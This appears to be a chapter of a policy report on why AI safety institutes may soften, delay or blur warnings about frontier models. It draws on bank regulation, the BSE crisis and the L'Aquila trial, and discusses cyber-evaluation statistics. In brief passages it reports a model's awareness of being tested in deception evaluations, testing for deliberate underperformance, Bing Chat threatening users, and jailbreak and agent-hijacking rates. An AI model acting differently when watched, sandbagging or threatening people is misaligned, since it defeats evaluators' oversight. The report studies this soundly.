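An AI safety institute could face the same problems as bank supervisors and utility commissioners. A developer knows how much a warning hurts it, but people harmed by a model the institute didn't flag may never learn that the model played a part. If the institute warns about a model after release, it may also have to admit that its earlier tests missed the danger.

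British and American evaluators also have a reason to be lenient because they depend on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models. A developer that dislikes a finding can complain, send its next model late, allow less time for testing, or withhold it. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that some analysts worried that the institutes' close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

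The threshold formula from earlier can include this risk. For the institute that received a quarter of the blame for missed hazards and all of the blame for false alarms, a missed hazard meant a loss of 2.25 units, a false alarm meant a loss of 1, and the decision threshold was about 0.31. If a false alarm also brings a 20 percent chance that the developer stops cooperating, and the institute counts that as a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from a false alarm rises to 3 units and the threshold rises to 3/5.25, or about 0.57. If the developer is just as likely to stop cooperating after a correct warning, the threshold rises to about 0.92, so the institute would warn only when it was nearly certain of a hazard.

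An institute may also value access to models for the public's sake. If it overstates a minor danger this year and loses the chance to test a much more capable model next year, the public could be worse off. This reasoning resembles Morrison and White's argument for secret bank rescues, and it has the same weakness. Officials can always tell themselves that the next model will matter more, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are right.

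Developers also have reasons to keep cooperating. A company may want the institute's expertise, or may want to tell customers that a government has tested its model. Withdrawing right after a critical finding could look worse than the finding itself. AISI's access was interrupted in 2026, but access can be interrupted for reasons other than a developer's displeasure. Officials' incentive to be lenient or silent depends on how likely they think a withdrawal is, which may differ from the actual likelihood.

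The AI Office should face less pressure to be lenient, because it can demand documents and access by law. If depending on developers for access makes evaluators lenient, the Office should be more willing than the British and American institutes to record a finding that a developer disputes. But this comparison will be an imperfect test, because the Office has few staff and still needs the companies' engineers to explain their systems.

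Ministers can create a similar dependence. A government that has just announced a large investment by an AI company will not welcome a warning about that company's model, and it controls the institute's budget and mandate. A disaster would embarrass the same ministers, but it might happen after they have left office.

An institute's past verdicts may also discourage it from issuing warnings. Suppose it tests a model in January and reports nothing alarming, then finds in September that the same model can break into hospital networks with better tools. A warning would help hospitals protect themselves, but it would also raise questions about the January test. Boot and Thakor's model suggests that officials would wait, perhaps by asking for another round of testing. Their leniency could also make developers less careful before release, just as bankers take more risk when they expect regulators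 to delay closing banks.

AISI's refusal to certify models as safe may reduce this problem, because an institute that never called a model safe has less to retract. It can also truthfully say that the tools available to users have improved since the first test.

After a catastrophe that investigators could clearly trace to one model, evaluators would expect much more of the blame for the next missed hazard, and developers would find it harder to punish them for caution. If the institute in the example received all the blame for missed hazards and no longer feared losing access, its threshold would fall from 0.57 to 0.10. If most false alarms also stopped drawing blame, the institute would become too cautious.

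The possibility of a catastrophe may not be enough to make regulators act early. Bank supervisors know that bank failures are highly visible, but they still delay, because a failure next year may be someone else's responsibility or may not happen at all.

### Blame avoidance or industry capture?

Many people would say more simply that a regulator is lenient because the industry controls it, which economists call capture. In the crudest form, a company pays for favorable decisions. *Power Play* describes how prosecutors charged the Ohio utility FirstEnergy with bribing state politicians to put a friendly lobbyist in charge of the utilities commission and to pass a law bailing out its nuclear plants. It adds that campaign contributions may produce similar results legally, because the politicians who receive them have power over regulators.

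Leaver's results are evidence against the idea that companies mainly bribed commissioners directly. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies influenced the politicians above the commissioners, since longer terms for commissioners need not make that kind of capture easier. An AI developer could also influence an institute without paying anyone, for example if evaluators came from the company, hoped to return to it, or had come to share its view of the risks.

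Capture and blame avoidance predict the same lenient report, but they differ on when the leniency should appear:

| Situation | If officials are avoiding blame | If industry has captured them |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice to ministers that the developer will never see | Franker than the published report | As lenient as the published report |
| Two developers with similar models, only one of which complains loudly | The loud developer gets gentler treatment | The developer with closer ties gets gentler treatment |
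| A model the institute passed earlier, compared with a new one from the same company | More reluctance to criticize the earlier model | Little difference |
| Outside researchers begin to publicize missed hazards | Officials quickly become stricter | Officials change only if someone forces them to |

Brown and Dinç found that supervisors protected failing banks mainly before elections. This timing fits blame avoidance better than permanent control by bankers, because a supervisor under such control would protect failing banks all the time. However, bankers might also gain influence when politicians need campaign money.

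For AI safety institutes, the most useful evidence would be pairs of documents about the same model, one confidential and one public. Suppose evaluators told a minister that a model was probably dangerous but published only that the results were inconclusive. The private warning would be evidence that they had not adopted the developer's view, but they might have softened the public version to avoid helping attackers rather than to avoid blame. A comparison would have to focus on differences that security could not explain, such as a lower stated probability of danger in the public version when neither version gave technical details.

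## What do evaluators do when test results are ambiguous?

Evaluators who call a result inconclusive may be avoiding blame, but often the result really is inconclusive. Tests of AI models leave so much room for honest doubt that an official can avoid giving a verdict without saying anything false.

### Why one result can support two conclusions

Evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes ways to reveal more of a model's abilities, including better prompts, extra training, and software that lets it use tools. AISI wrote that it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's abilities, for instance by tuning their setup on the same tasks they later use to score it.

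The result also depends on how much computing the model is allowed to use. One of AISI's hardest tests is The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues used for their lowest threshold. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A model may use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) on each attempt, and the best models were still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might get further.

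A model's failure on a test can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

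Some models notice when they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the testing group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 showed this awareness in 22 percent of samples from its deception tests. Apollo also tested for deliberate underperformance and found none, but the model's awareness made this result harder to interpret.

Another problem is the small number of attempts. AISI usually reports ten attempts at The Last Ones, and a model might succeed in 2 of them. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would succeed in 2 or fewer in about 5 percent of such tests, and one with a true rate of 5 percent would succeed in 2 or more in about 9 percent. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval. The version Anterola and colleagues use excludes a success rate only if, at that rate, either a result at least as low as the observed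 one or a result at least as high would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. For 20 in 100, it would run from about 13 to 29 percent, but a hundred attempts could use 10 billion tokens.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of this interval to be above zero so that their threshold won't depend on one lucky attempt. But a single success always lifts the lower end above zero, so the threshold still depends on one attempt. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would cross it in 40 percent of ten-attempt tests.

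Evaluators could infer little about harm even from a precise score. The Last Ones is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. But a real attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, unless the early failures alert the victim.

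Harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. These figures rest on the provisional assumptions described earlier, so they are weak forecasts.

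### Two burdens of proof

When test results are ambiguous, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. An official can wait to act until testers have shown that a model is dangerous, or can keep restrictions in place until testers have ruled danger out.

Suppose an institute considers a model dangerous if it can complete an attack at least 30 percent of the time, and it makes ten attempts. An official who wants proof of danger would restrict the model only if the whole confidence interval was above 30 percent, which takes at least 7 successes. An official who wants danger ruled out would allow the model only if the whole interval was below 30 percent, but even with 0 successes the interval would reach 31 percent. The first official would therefore allow the model after any result from 0 to 6 successes, and the second would restrict it. If the model failed all ten attempts and then an eleventh,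 the second official could allow it, so the decision can depend on the number of attempts as well as their results.

Drug companies already have to satisfy something like the second official. OpenAI applied a similar burden to its own model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The company's internal rules rate a model's cyber capability as "High" if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out large-scale attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past attacks causing severe harm had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill and considered success on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

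Failing any of the three tests ruled out High capability, but passing all three did not establish it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had High capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out that the model did.

OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough. On the benchmark OpenAI used for consistency, that model scored 87 percent and the newer one 90 percent, a gap of only about three attempts out of 102. The gap was much larger on the test of complete attacks, where the pass rate rose from 53 to 80 percent.

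A precaution can also sound like a finding when people repeat it. For example, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it released the model under stricter protections without being sure they were needed. In both cases the company could still sell the product, and a demanding burden of proof is much easier to accept when failing to meet it doesn't stop a release.

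OpenAI was less demanding about its next level, "Critical." A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 spent several days searching widely used software for flaws. It found credible leads but did not produce a complete working attack, and OpenAI concluded that it lacked Critical capability. In the same document, OpenAI called its evaluations a "lower bound" on what the model could do, so the failure did not strictly rule out Critical capability. However, these were unusually intensive tests on real software, and a developer that waited for certainty might never release anything. OpenAI later rated its GPT-5.6 models High but below Critical too.

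It gets harder to rule out danger as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if the model had not crossed the threshold, so less would depend on that judgment.

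### When "inconclusive" is the safest answer

Suppose the official in the earlier decision rule can also call the result inconclusive and ask for more time. A missed hazard and a false alarm each bring blame of 1, and delay brings blame of 0.3 whether or not the model is dangerous. If p is the probability of danger, the expected blame is p for allowing the model and 1 − p for restricting it. Delay brings the least expected blame when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, because 0.3 is then smaller than both p and 1 − p.

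The official delays over a wider range of probabilities when delay brings less blame. If hardly anyone notices a postponed verdict and the blame is only 0.05, the official delays at any probability between 5 and 95 percent. If the developer has announced a launch date and journalists are waiting for the institute's result, the blame for delay might rise to 0.45, and the official would delay only between 45 and 55 percent. At 0.5, delay brings as much blame as a coin toss between the other two choices, and the range disappears.

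The two mistakes need not bring equal blame. If a missed hazard costs the official A, a false alarm costs B and delay costs d, the official delays when p is between

d / A and 1 − d / B

The institute in the earlier example that feared losing access to models faced a loss of 2.25 for a missed hazard and 3 for a false alarm. If it could also delay its verdict at a loss of 0.3, it would do so whenever it put the probability of a hazard between 13 and 90 percent.

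Delay often benefits the public too, but only if the extra testing reveals something useful, whereas this official benefits regardless.

Delay limits an official's expected blame to 0.3 only if the official never has to give an answer. Suppose the probability of danger is 50 percent, so that deciding at once carries an expected blame of 0.5, and another test would give the right answer 60 percent of the time. Deciding after that test would carry an expected blame of 0.4, and adding the 0.3 for the delay brings the total to 0.7. Without a good test, officials therefore have little reason to delay unless they expect the question to lapse, in which case they have a strong reason to.

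Evaluators can often leave ambiguous results about an AI model unresolved. A drug stays off the market while its application is undecided, but a developer that volunteers a model for testing in Britain or the United States can generally release it while evaluators are still working. The AI Office may be examining a model that is already on sale. In these cases, an inconclusive result has nearly the same effect as allowing the release, except that the institute hasn't approved anything. The American order's 30-day limit on early government access may discourage slow testing, but it doesn't require anyone to reach a conclusion by then.

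### What evaluators would do to avoid a verdict

If blame affects evaluators in this way, they would probably ask for more tests, publish scores without saying whether they indicate danger, leave the verdict to someone else, or adopt a threshold that others already use. Each of these choices also has a respectable scientific reason.

The most natural response to an ambiguous result is more testing. In its early lessons, AISI described a trial system with three levels. Automated tests take a few days. If they produce worrying or surprising results, AISI spends another week or two on tests with more human involvement, and serious concerns can lead to several weeks of work by outside experts. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but reassuring results don't get a second look. Further testing can correct a false alarm, but a dangerous model that looks harmless in the automated tests may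 never reach the second level. AISI recognized this problem and called it an open question how far the automated tests could stand in for the more intensive ones. One remedy is to start second-level testing at results well below the point of real concern.

In its reports on Mythos Preview, AISI published success rates and explained the limits of its tests, but it did not say whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. It had written in its early lessons that it wanted to decide in advance which results would count as crossing one. A cautious scientist would have good reason to hold back, since the simulated networks had no defenders and AISI could not tell how the model would perform against a well-protected target. OpenAI's summary of the American center's findings on GPT-5.5 also gave no classification. The center's experts saw a "marginal increase" in cyber capability over GPT-5.3-Codex.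 That comparison is useful, but it sounds more reassuring than it is, because OpenAI was already treating the older model as High.

AISI leaves the verdict to others partly because it has no legal power to block a release, and it has always refused to certify models as safe. A developer also knows more about its own safeguards and customers, and ministers have a better claim to decide how much risk the country should accept. The drawback is that everyone can end up relying on everyone else. The developer can say that a government tested the model, the institute can say that the developer made the decision, and a minister can say that no official recommended stopping the release.

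Officials who copy someone else's threshold can point to others who made the same choice if it turns out to be wrong. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds because they also make results comparable and stop developers from competing to have the weakest rules. But a borrowed number may not fit its new use. Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates with $1 billion, a figure from laws in California and New York. California's law applies it to damage from a single incident, while their estimates add up many small attacks over a year. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference point, but an official who wants to avoid blame might be less careful.

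One way to tell scientific caution from self-protection is to ask the evaluator what result would change the verdict. An evaluator with a scientific reason for delay should be able to name one, and should doubt reassuring results as readily as alarming ones. AISI says it drafts its methods and the general form of its conclusions before it receives a model. If it also published the scores it would find worrying, outsiders could check whether it had stuck to them.

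### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues compare two models that appeared in April 2026. They report that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They argue that the developers responded differently because only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold. OpenAI treated its model as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's safety policy required nothing.

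The scores are less settled than this suggests:

| Source | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April | not tested | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI, April | 1 of 10 | not named |
| AISI, May | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| Anterola and colleagues, July | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for the 2 in 10, but the card's web version gives 1 in 10. AISI later reported 3 in 10 without explaining the difference. The 6 in 10 for Mythos Preview comes from a version that AISI received after its first report, so the score published in the month Anthropic announced its decision was 3 in 10.

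Even scores of 2 and 6 would not clearly show that one model was stronger. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least that large would appear in about 17 percent of such comparisons. For AISI's own scores of 3 and 6, the figure is about 37 percent. Other tests do suggest that Mythos Preview was stronger at some tasks, but ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to establish that.

OpenAI had treated its models as High since GPT-5.3-Codex, which never completed The Last Ones, so GPT-5.5's result did not prompt that classification. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for GPT-5.5 and released the model generally, with fewer restrictions for approved security professionals.

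Although Anthropic had no threshold, it kept Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did so mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic stated that its safety policy had not required this decision.

The company without a formal threshold therefore imposed the tighter restriction. The case supports Anterola and colleagues' complaint that developers' rules are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that companies without thresholds are careless. Much depended on the companies' own judgment. AISI published scores, warnings about their limits and basic security advice. If Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, AISI's published report would have contained no verdict against that decision.

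Anthropic was also moving away from yes-or-no judgments in other areas. It wrote that it was "hard to be confident" about whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. Its system cards now put less emphasis on tests that "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This change may be better science, because a single cutoff hides a lot of relevant evidence, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company's own evidence required it to act.

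### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Evaluators who hesitate over ambiguous results can find support in a wider debate about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill. He and several members of Congress had objected that it addressed dangers nobody had observed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there are no past data to check them against. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by 17 researchers, argues that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before they adopt policies that commit them heavily.

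This position has merit because someone who accepts speculation as enough reason to act can justify almost any restriction, and false alarms also do harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. When Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a record without accidents proves little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

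Casper and colleagues add that industries have previously used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." They also point out that 5 of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that the article did not list. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The biases that Casper and colleagues describe mostly hide harm, although researchers who study AI dangers may have an interest in finding them.

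Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to the decision rule used here, which is of little use if nobody can estimate the probability of danger. But an official who lets a model through because the evidence is weak is still acting as if that probability were below the threshold, even if they refuse to give a number.

The two sides are closer on policy than they sound. The 17 researchers want strong evidence for policies that are hard to reverse, while Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure requirements for companies. Both positions fit the decision rule, because a less burdensome measure needs less evidence to justify it. With the public losses used earlier, 9 for a missed hazard and 1 for a false alarm, the threshold for restricting a model was 10 percent. If the loss from an unnecessary disclosure requirement is only 0.1, the government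 should impose one when the probability of a hazard is just over 1 percent, provided that disclosure would prevent the harm as well as a restriction would. It usually wouldn't, so the actual threshold would be higher.

More disclosure would leave evaluators with fewer honest reasons to call a result inconclusive, though some would remain. For example, AISI tested Mythos Preview directly and still could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended network.

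## How does fear of blame change what evaluators say about uncertainty?

Even after evaluators have reached a judgment about a model, fear of blame may change what they tell other people. For example, they might privately think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could help an ordinary criminal break into a power company's network, but publish something other than that estimate.

Evaluators who fear blame could write that they found no evidence of a serious threat. This may be true, but it gives false reassurance if readers take it to mean that the model is harmless. They could exaggerate and write that the model endangers the country's electricity supply. They could be vague and write that it may pose risks in some circumstances, which would fit any outcome. They could also publish nothing.

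Officials who want to avoid blame are safest reassuring people when a warning would cause trouble at once and any harm would come years later. Exaggerating the risk is safest soon after a disaster, when nobody wants to be the official who missed the next one. Officials who have to make a statement and expect criticism either way are safest being vague. Saying nothing protects them only while outsiders don't know there is a result to publish, because an official caught withholding one may be blamed for both the harm and the secrecy.

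Vague language can mislead even the people who write it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. All of them could have said they were right whatever happened, though nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid blame.

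### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. It looked similar to scrapie, a sheep disease that had never been known to harm people. In 1989 a group of experts advising the government concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials mostly repeated the first half of that conclusion. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

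On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. By 2000, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying of the human form, according to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000). The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction", but the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake.

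The government had introduced precautions in case BSE could infect people, including a ban on using cattle brains and spinal cords in human food. Beef was supposed to be safe if slaughterhouses followed these rules, but the BSE Inquiry pointed out that some official statements left out this condition. This was part of the problem, because it led the public to believe not only that beef was safe but also that BSE could not infect humans.

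Reassurance may also have made the precautions less effective. Officials did not tell the people carrying out and enforcing the rules that BSE might pose a risk to humans. A slaughterhouse inspector who thinks a rule is a formality has little reason to check for scraps of spinal cord. The inquiry found that many people believed BSE was harmless to humans, and that this belief affected how rigorously the rules were applied.

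The evidence that officials were avoiding blame is weak. They seem to have been sincere, and the inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favoring farmers over consumers. But an official who cared only about avoiding blame might have done the same thing. A warning in 1990 would have damaged the beef industry within days, and everyone would have known who issued it, while the disease took years to appear.

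When the harm became known in 1996, people were angrier because they had been reassured. They felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about other risks. An AI safety institute could make the same mistake by reporting that a model is acceptable with its safeguards in place. If a minister repeats only that the model is acceptable, the public will not know how much that depends on the safeguards.

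### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Such tremors usually end without a major earthquake, but they make one somewhat more likely. Officials were worried about panic because a local technician was predicting a large earthquake from radon gas measurements.

Italy's Major Risks Commission, a government panel of experts, met in L'Aquila on March 31. In a television interview the same day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the country's Civil Protection agency, described the tremors there as favorable because they were releasing energy. Seismologists don't consider this reassuring. On April 6 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors said De Bernardinis's comments had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

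In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Judge Marco Billi said their offense was a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk (ZME Science, 2015). He rejected the common description of the case as a conviction for failing to predict an earthquake.

An appeals court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* describes as suspended. Italy's highest court then rejected the prosecutors' and civil parties' appeals against the scientists' acquittal, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. The judges found that the scientists had neither raised undue alarm nor played down the risk, but that De Bernardinis had wrongly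 reassured the public.

So in the end the courts punished false reassurance, not an honest statement of uncertainty, which should encourage scientists to be candid. But the proceedings took about five years, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015), and the scientists faced prison sentences for two of those years. The public also remained angry after the acquittal. Residents outside the appeals court shouted "shame" and said that the state had acquitted itself, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

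The ruling could also make scientists slower to correct officials who misrepresent their findings. It did not hold the scientists responsible for what De Bernardinis told the public, so others may conclude that they are legally safe if they keep to technical statements. If an AI institute reported a 20 percent chance of danger and a minister announced that the model was safe, the institute's evaluators could be accurate and face no legal risk while the public remained misinformed.

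International bodies warned that the risk of prosecution would discourage scientists from advising governments. That risk may also have led to more public warnings. In January 2013, while the convictions still stood, Italian authorities warned residents of the Garfagnana area in Tuscany that a stronger earthquake might follow a recent one, and many people spent a winter night outdoors. No strong earthquake came, but the warning may still have been right, since the area has had destructive earthquakes before. One case also can't show that the trial caused the warning.

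### Accurate but underconfident forecasts

Excessive caution would be easier to detect if evaluators gave probabilities and outsiders could later check what happened. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did such a check in 2014 with 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that would not, but they were underconfident. An analyst is underconfident if, for example, events they consider 80 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time.

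Accountability could be one reason the analysts were underconfident. They have to defend their forecasts to superiors and policymakers, who may remember a confident mistake for much longer than a timid success. This would explain why the analysts were more underconfident when a forecast mattered more for policy. They were also more underconfident about harder questions, whereas people in laboratory studies tend to be overconfident about those.

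However, Mandel and Barnes had no comparison group of analysts who did not have to answer for their forecasts. Important forecasts may also go through more rounds of editing, and each editor may tone down the language for reasons unrelated to blame. The analysts made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent, where someone who mainly wanted to avoid commitment would put them. If they feared blame, the fear seems to have made them express slightly less confidence rather than withhold judgment.

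Understating confidence can still change a decision, making it either more or less cautious. Suppose the evidence justifies a 5 percent chance that an AI model is dangerous, but an underconfident evaluator reports 12 percent. A minister who restricts models above 10 percent would restrict this one unnecessarily. If the evidence about another model justifies 97 percent and the evaluator reports 88, a minister who wants to be 95 percent sure before acting would not restrict it.

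The Canadian study worked because most political forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, whereas many statements about AI models never do. If an institute reports that a model could help an attacker and nobody attacks, the report might have been mistaken, the warning might have worked, or perhaps no capable attacker tried. Scoring forecasts therefore helps AI institutes less than it helps intelligence agencies.

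### When agencies stay silent

In 2013, Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom studied how Israel's banking regulator responded to publicly expressed opinions about it. The regulator tended to stay silent on issues where its reputation was strong or that were outside its jurisdiction, and to respond about core work where its reputation was weaker or still developing.

An agency's silence is therefore not necessarily a sign of guilt. If AI institutes behave the same way, one with a strong record in cyber testing might ignore a critic of its hacking tests but quickly answer a critic of its newer work on manipulation.

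These results come from a single regulator. Ignoring a critic also differs from withholding a finding, because the critic has already made the issue public, while outsiders may not know that an unpublished finding exists. This also makes it hard to interpret the halt in American publication, which the next section describes.

Criticism may also affect what agencies write in their scientific assessments. Food safety agencies sometimes disagree about the same chemical. In 2013, France's agency warned that bisphenol A, used in some plastics and can linings, might harm the unborn children of exposed women, but in 2015 the European Food Safety Authority found no health concern at typical levels of exposure. In 2018, Dovilė Rimkutė argued that threats to agencies' reputations help explain differences in their assessments. An agency accused of neglecting consumers has a reason to emphasize possible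 harm, while one accused of poor science has a reason to stay close to the strongest evidence.

Fear of blame can change what evaluators say about uncertainty without making them lie. Two groups of scientists can choose different studies, safety margins and wording, and each can defend its choices honestly. It is hard to establish whether fear of blame motivated those choices, because agencies with different reputations often also have different legal duties and experts.

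### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Officials often assume that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this assumption in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

When the text gave a numerical range, readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Trust fell more when the text expressed the uncertainty in words, for instance by saying the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower. An official who replaces a range with a vague phrase to protect the agency's credibility may therefore damage it more than the range would have.

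Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and colleagues tested what happens after an apparent mistake, which those experiments didn't. They asked people to judge an expert who had called an event, such as a volcanic hazard, unlikely before it happened. People thought less of the expert even though unlikely events sometimes happen, much as Baron and Hershey's students thought less of the physician whose patient died. Their opinion fell least when the expert had given a numerical forecast, whether a single figure or a range.

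One possible reason is that "20 percent" makes clear that the event could happen, while many people hear "unlikely" as a prediction that it won't. This suggests that, after an attack, an AI institute could more easily defend having said "we put the chance at about 20 percent" than "the model is unlikely to be dangerous".

Evaluators who fear blame still have some reason to doubt this advice. The participants were judging experts they had never met, in situations that had not hurt them. After a real attack on a hospital, a minister or a judge might find the 20 percent estimate in an institute's files and ask why nobody had acted on it. An official who had written only that the model might pose risks would be harder to blame. The experiments suggest that evaluators' fear of losing the public's trust is exaggerated, but they provide little evidence about the fear of losing a job, which might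 seem reasonable to the Italian scientists who were tried and eventually acquitted.

### CAISI on DeepSeek

Two published documents show how differently institutes can write about uncertainty. On September 30, 2025, CAISI, as the American center was then called, released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the release that announced the results, the main figures were:

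- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
- Agents based on that model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- One American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
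- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The release gives no ranges for these figures. This hardly matters for the first figure, because even if CAISI had tried only 50 requests on each side, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 83 to 99 percent and 2 to 19 percent, which are far apart. The second figure could be much less stable, because a ratio can change a lot when one of its numbers is small. If attackers had diverted DeepSeek's agents in 36 of 100 attempts and the American ones in 3, the ratio would be 12. With 2 successes against the American agents, it would be 18, and with 5, about 7.

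The release also goes quickly from measurements to judgments. NIST wrote that the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, but did not estimate how likely or severe any harm would be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was much less cautious in the same release, saying that the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

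Journalists adopted the stronger language. Axios headlined its story *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) repeated Lutnick's warning and described the models as slower than some American rivals, although none of the key findings in the release concerned speed.

The theory of blame avoidance predicts confident wording here, because CAISI did not depend on DeepSeek for early access and few people in Washington would have complained if it had been too hard on a Chinese company. But the wording has simpler explanations. The president's AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, some of the differences were very large, and news releases usually have fewer caveats than technical reports. Lutnick may also have wanted to promote American companies,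 which would be seeking credit rather than avoiding blame.

The center's later publications give more detail about uncertainty. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI put error bars on its charts of how often attackers hijacked the model. Its evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, included results that favored the Chinese company. CAISI reported that V4 Pro scored 74 percent on a science benchmark, compared with 72 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but only 32 percent in cyber skills, compared with 71 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Since these were Chinese models too, the developer's nationality can't by itself explain the tone of the 2025 release. But the later examples come from technical assessments, so the comparison doesn't show that the center had become more cautious.

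### AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK's AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 models in two years. Before then, it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's list of publications still included no second edition in autumn 2026.

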